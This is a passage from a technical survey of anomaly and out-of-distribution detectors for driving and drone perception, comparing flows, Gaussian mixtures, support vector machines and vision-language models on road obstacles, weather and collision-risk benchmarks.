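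Flows on raw pixels fail partly because, as Kirichenko and colleagues found, they mostly learn how neighbouring pixels relate. Feature vectors have no neighbouring pixels and carry more information about objects. In *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows*, Cook, Lavoie and Waslander (2024) fitted flows to image classifiers' features. After a single pass through the training data, a flow separated ImageNet photographs from pictures of textures with an AUROC of 0.982. This is a relatively easy test, because textures look very different from most photographs. Le Lan and Dinh's objection also still applies, because a feature vector is just another choice of coordinates.

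### Obstacles on the road

The table compares three of the five methods, using features from a large version of CLIP and from SwinB, the larger of two versions of Grounding DINO.

| Features and method | Real obstacles: AUROC | FPR95 | Painted objects: AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, support vector machine | 0.94 | 24% | 0.93 | 54% |
| CLIP, mixture of Gaussians | 0.94 | 23% | 0.94 | 53% |
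| CLIP, flow | 0.88 | 37% | 0.94 | 43% |
| Grounding DINO, support vector machine | 0.84 | 54% | 0.58 | 85% |
| Grounding DINO, mixture of Gaussians | 0.91 | 32% | 0.76 | 58% |
| Grounding DINO, flow | 0.95 | 16% | 0.99 | 2% |

The choice of method made little difference to the AUROC with CLIP's features, but with Grounding DINO's features, the checker ranged from nearly useless to nearly perfect on the painted objects, depending on the method. The two cosine scores did about as badly there as the support vector machine. A plausible reason is that all three treat every direction in the feature space alike, while painted objects move the features in directions in which good images hardly vary. The mixture and the flow can both account for how much good images vary in each direction.

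The support vector machine's settings may partly explain its weakness. Keser and colleagues chose the kernel and ν that gave the reference images the highest average score, but different kernels produce scores on different scales.

In both tests, a checker might respond to something besides the obstacle. The images of real obstacles come from a different collection, so the checker might respond to the camera or the place. The painted objects avoid this problem because the rest of the image is from Cityscapes, but the generative model may have left traces that a flow can detect.

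Broad training still clearly helped. The same type of network trained only on ImageNet, also with a flow, had an FPR95 of 44% on real obstacles and 53% on painted ones. A nearest-neighbour checker using features from a street-scene network trained on Cityscapes accepted 78% of the real obstacles and 91% of the painted ones.

### Light fog and real rain

No single combination was best in all weather, as the FPR95 figures show.

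| Condition | Grounding DINO, flow | CLIP, support vector machine |
|---|---|---|
| Light artificial fog | 36% | 79% |
| Heavy artificial fog | 0% | 32% |
| Artificial rain | 0% | 1% |
| Real fog | 8% | 6% |
| Real night | 2% | 12% |
| Real rain | 35% | 14% |
| Real snow | 4% | 4% |

The artificial rain puts drops on the lens. The real rain images mostly show wet roads and leftover moisture, which change the picture much less, and on these images the old support vector machine beat the flow. Light fog also changes the picture only slightly. Accepting such images is harmless if the monitored network still performs well on them, but Keser and colleagues did not report its errors in fog or rain.

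DINOv2 trailed in most of these tests, although its training collection included Cityscapes and ACDC. For ordinary photographs, however, *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that DINOv2 beat the other pretrained networks by a wide margin with a nearest-neighbour score, and that CLIP separated closely related categories poorly. Engineers therefore can't choose a network from a general ranking, because the best one depends on the anomalies they expect.

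### Keeping the most familiar images

Keser and colleagues also tested whether familiarity is related to errors. They ran the Indian images through three networks trained on Cityscapes to label every pixel of a street scene, and used the Grounding DINO flow to rank the images by familiarity. They scored the predictions by mean overlap, which is the area shared by the prediction and the truth divided by the total area the two cover, calculated for each class and averaged over the classes.

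| Indian images kept | Mean overlap, ResNet-50 | Mean overlap, MobileNetV3 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 43.6% | 34.2% |
| Most familiar 75% | 44.7% | 35.4% |
| Most familiar 50% | 46.9% | 36.6% |
| Most familiar 25% | 49.4% | 38.4% |

The score improved steadily for all three networks, so it carries some information about errors without any access to the network that makes them. But a gain of 5.8 points required discarding three quarters of the images, and the predictions on the rest were still poor. The test also used a far looser threshold than a real checker would. With a threshold that accepts 95% of the German test images, the same flow would reject practically every Indian image, including those the network handles well.

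Keser and colleagues call their method unsupervised. They fit the feature models on good images alone but use a few good images and a few anomalies to set the threshold, so the whole pipeline is not strictly one-class. The AUROC and FPR95 figures don't depend on that threshold, and a team without anomalies could set one from good images using the methods described earlier.

Speed is another limit. On a data-centre graphics card, SwinB processed 16 full-size images a second, too few for a camera that takes 30. The large CLIP network processed 31. Keser and colleagues suggest checking only some frames or shrinking the images. A smaller network is another option. For factory inspection on small computers, *Rethinking Continual Anomaly Detection on the Edge* (2026) takes its features from the smallest version of DINOv3, which has 21 million parameters.

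### When richer features hide the anomaly

Reiss, Cohen and Hoshen (2023) argue in *No Free Lunch* that checkers won't keep improving as pretrained networks grow, although these results might suggest otherwise. A feature vector that describes everything in an image also includes all the harmless variation, which can hide the one difference that matters.

Their simplest model has d independent features, each Gaussian with variance 1 in good data. An anomaly differs only in the first feature, which is shifted by Δ. The checker scores an input by its squared distance from the centre. For good data this averages d, with a standard deviation of √(2d). The anomaly raises the average by Δ², however many features there are. The signal therefore stays the same while the noise grows, and for large d the share of anomalies caught exceeds the false alarm rate by only about

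Δ² exp(−y²/2) / √(4πd)

where y is the threshold's distance above the good average in standard deviations. With Δ = 4 and a false alarm rate of 5%, a checker that uses only the relevant feature catches 98% of the anomalies. With 100 features it catches about 29%, and with 1,000 about 10%.

Reiss and colleagues then ran tests on real images. They treated one value of an attribute as normal, such as one facial expression, and the other values as anomalies. A nearest-neighbour checker used only the normal images. They also trained a linear classifier on the same features with labelled anomalies, to find out whether the features contained the necessary information. The table gives the AUROC with DINO's features.

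| Attribute that changes | Nearest neighbours | Linear classifier with labels |
|---|---|---|
| Person's identity | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Facial expression | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| Hair colour | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| Beard style | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| Camera height, pictures of cars | 0.77 | 0.84 |

The features contained most of the information about expressions and beards, but the distance to the nearest neighbours also reflected every other difference between two faces. In a harder version of the test, where several expressions counted as normal, training the network with expression labels raised the nearest-neighbour AUROC from 0.55 to 0.71, while training it with identity labels left the AUROC at 0.55.

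Keser and colleagues' results fit this argument only partly. The large CLIP network did better in real rain than several smaller ones, but the largest DINOv2, whose vectors have 1,536 numbers, did worse than CLIP almost everywhere. A flow on 768 numbers found nearly all the painted objects, which is consistent with the simple model because detection there depends on Δ, measured in standard deviations of good data. If an object shifts a feature that rarely varies by 20 standard deviations, a checker with 1,000 features still catches nearly every case. Having many features hurts most when the anomaly is subtle in every feature, as light fog and a wet road may be.

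A follow-up, *Representation Learning in Anomaly Detection* (2023), concludes that no single pretrained network will suit every task and that a checker should use the smallest set of attributes that includes the anomalous one. This advice is hard to follow because engineers rarely know that attribute in advance. Reiss and colleagues proved their claim only for the simple Gaussian case and did not analyse autoencoders.

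### Describing the scene in words

Engineers can use language to pick out the attributes that matter. *Language-Enhanced Latent Representations for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2024) uses CLIP, which produces comparable vectors for images and sentences. Engineers write descriptions of normal and abnormal driving situations, and the checker uses an image's similarity to each description as a feature, alone or together with CLIP's image features. People can read these features, but someone has to think of the abnormal situations first.

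A checker can also describe the scene in words and compare the descriptions. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) describes AESOP, a system that does this on a small drone. An object detector lists what the camera shows and where, and a small language model turns the list into a feature vector. The anomaly score is the negative of the highest cosine similarity between this vector and any vector from earlier normal flights. The threshold is the 95% quantile of the normal scores. To calculate those scores, the team compares each stored vector only with the others, because it would match itself perfectly.

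This fast check runs about 20 times a second on the drone. A familiarity score alone cannot separate dangerous anomalies from harmless ones, so an alarm starts a slower, larger language model that judges the danger. Meanwhile, the drone follows a path from which it can still reach its emergency landing sites. On written descriptions of air-taxi flights, GPT-4, reasoning step by step, chose a fallback in 89% of the dangerous anomalies and 10% of the harmless ones.

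The weak point was the language model's response time. In 500 simulated scenarios, the drone always reached the site that the model chose, compared with 23% for a planner that ignored the delay. But the simulation allowed 1.5 seconds for an answer, and GPT-4 took an average of 18.9 seconds in the team's measurements. At its simulated speed of 2.5 metres a second, the drone would fly 47 metres in that time. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes the same problem for robots in general, where a slow diagnosis can cause the collision it was meant to prevent. It lists faster alternatives, including a flow fitted on successful demonstrations, which gives a signal in less than 0.1 seconds.

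### Asking a vision-language model directly

A vision-language model takes an image and a question as input and outputs text. Marques, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested two such models in *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*. They drew a simulated car's planned path on its camera image and asked each model whether the path was safe. The models, Qwen3-VL and Cosmos-Reason2, were open, had about 8 billion parameters each, and had no extra training for the task. Qwen flagged 4.6% of the frames in which the path led to a collision within 2.5 seconds, and Cosmos flagged 39.1%.

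The models' internal features were more useful than their answers. Marques and colleagues used frames labelled safe or unsafe to train a linear classifier on the feature vector that each model computes just before it answers. They then set thresholds by a conformal method. It relies on the same ranking argument as the version described earlier, but uses labelled unsafe frames instead of good images, so it can limit missed hazards, here to 10%, rather than false alarms.

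With a single threshold for all scenes, the checkers fell short of that target on new scenarios, catching 77.5% of unsafe frames with Qwen's features and 80.5% with Cosmos's. Giving more weight to similar past scenes raised these figures to 89.6% and 88.4%, but the checkers then flagged 51.8% and 44.5% of safe frames. Only about a quarter of the flagged frames were unsafe, in a test where one frame in six led to a collision.

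The classifier and thresholds required 3,471 unsafe frames, so this is no longer one-class checking. The team could collect those frames because its collisions took place in a simulator.
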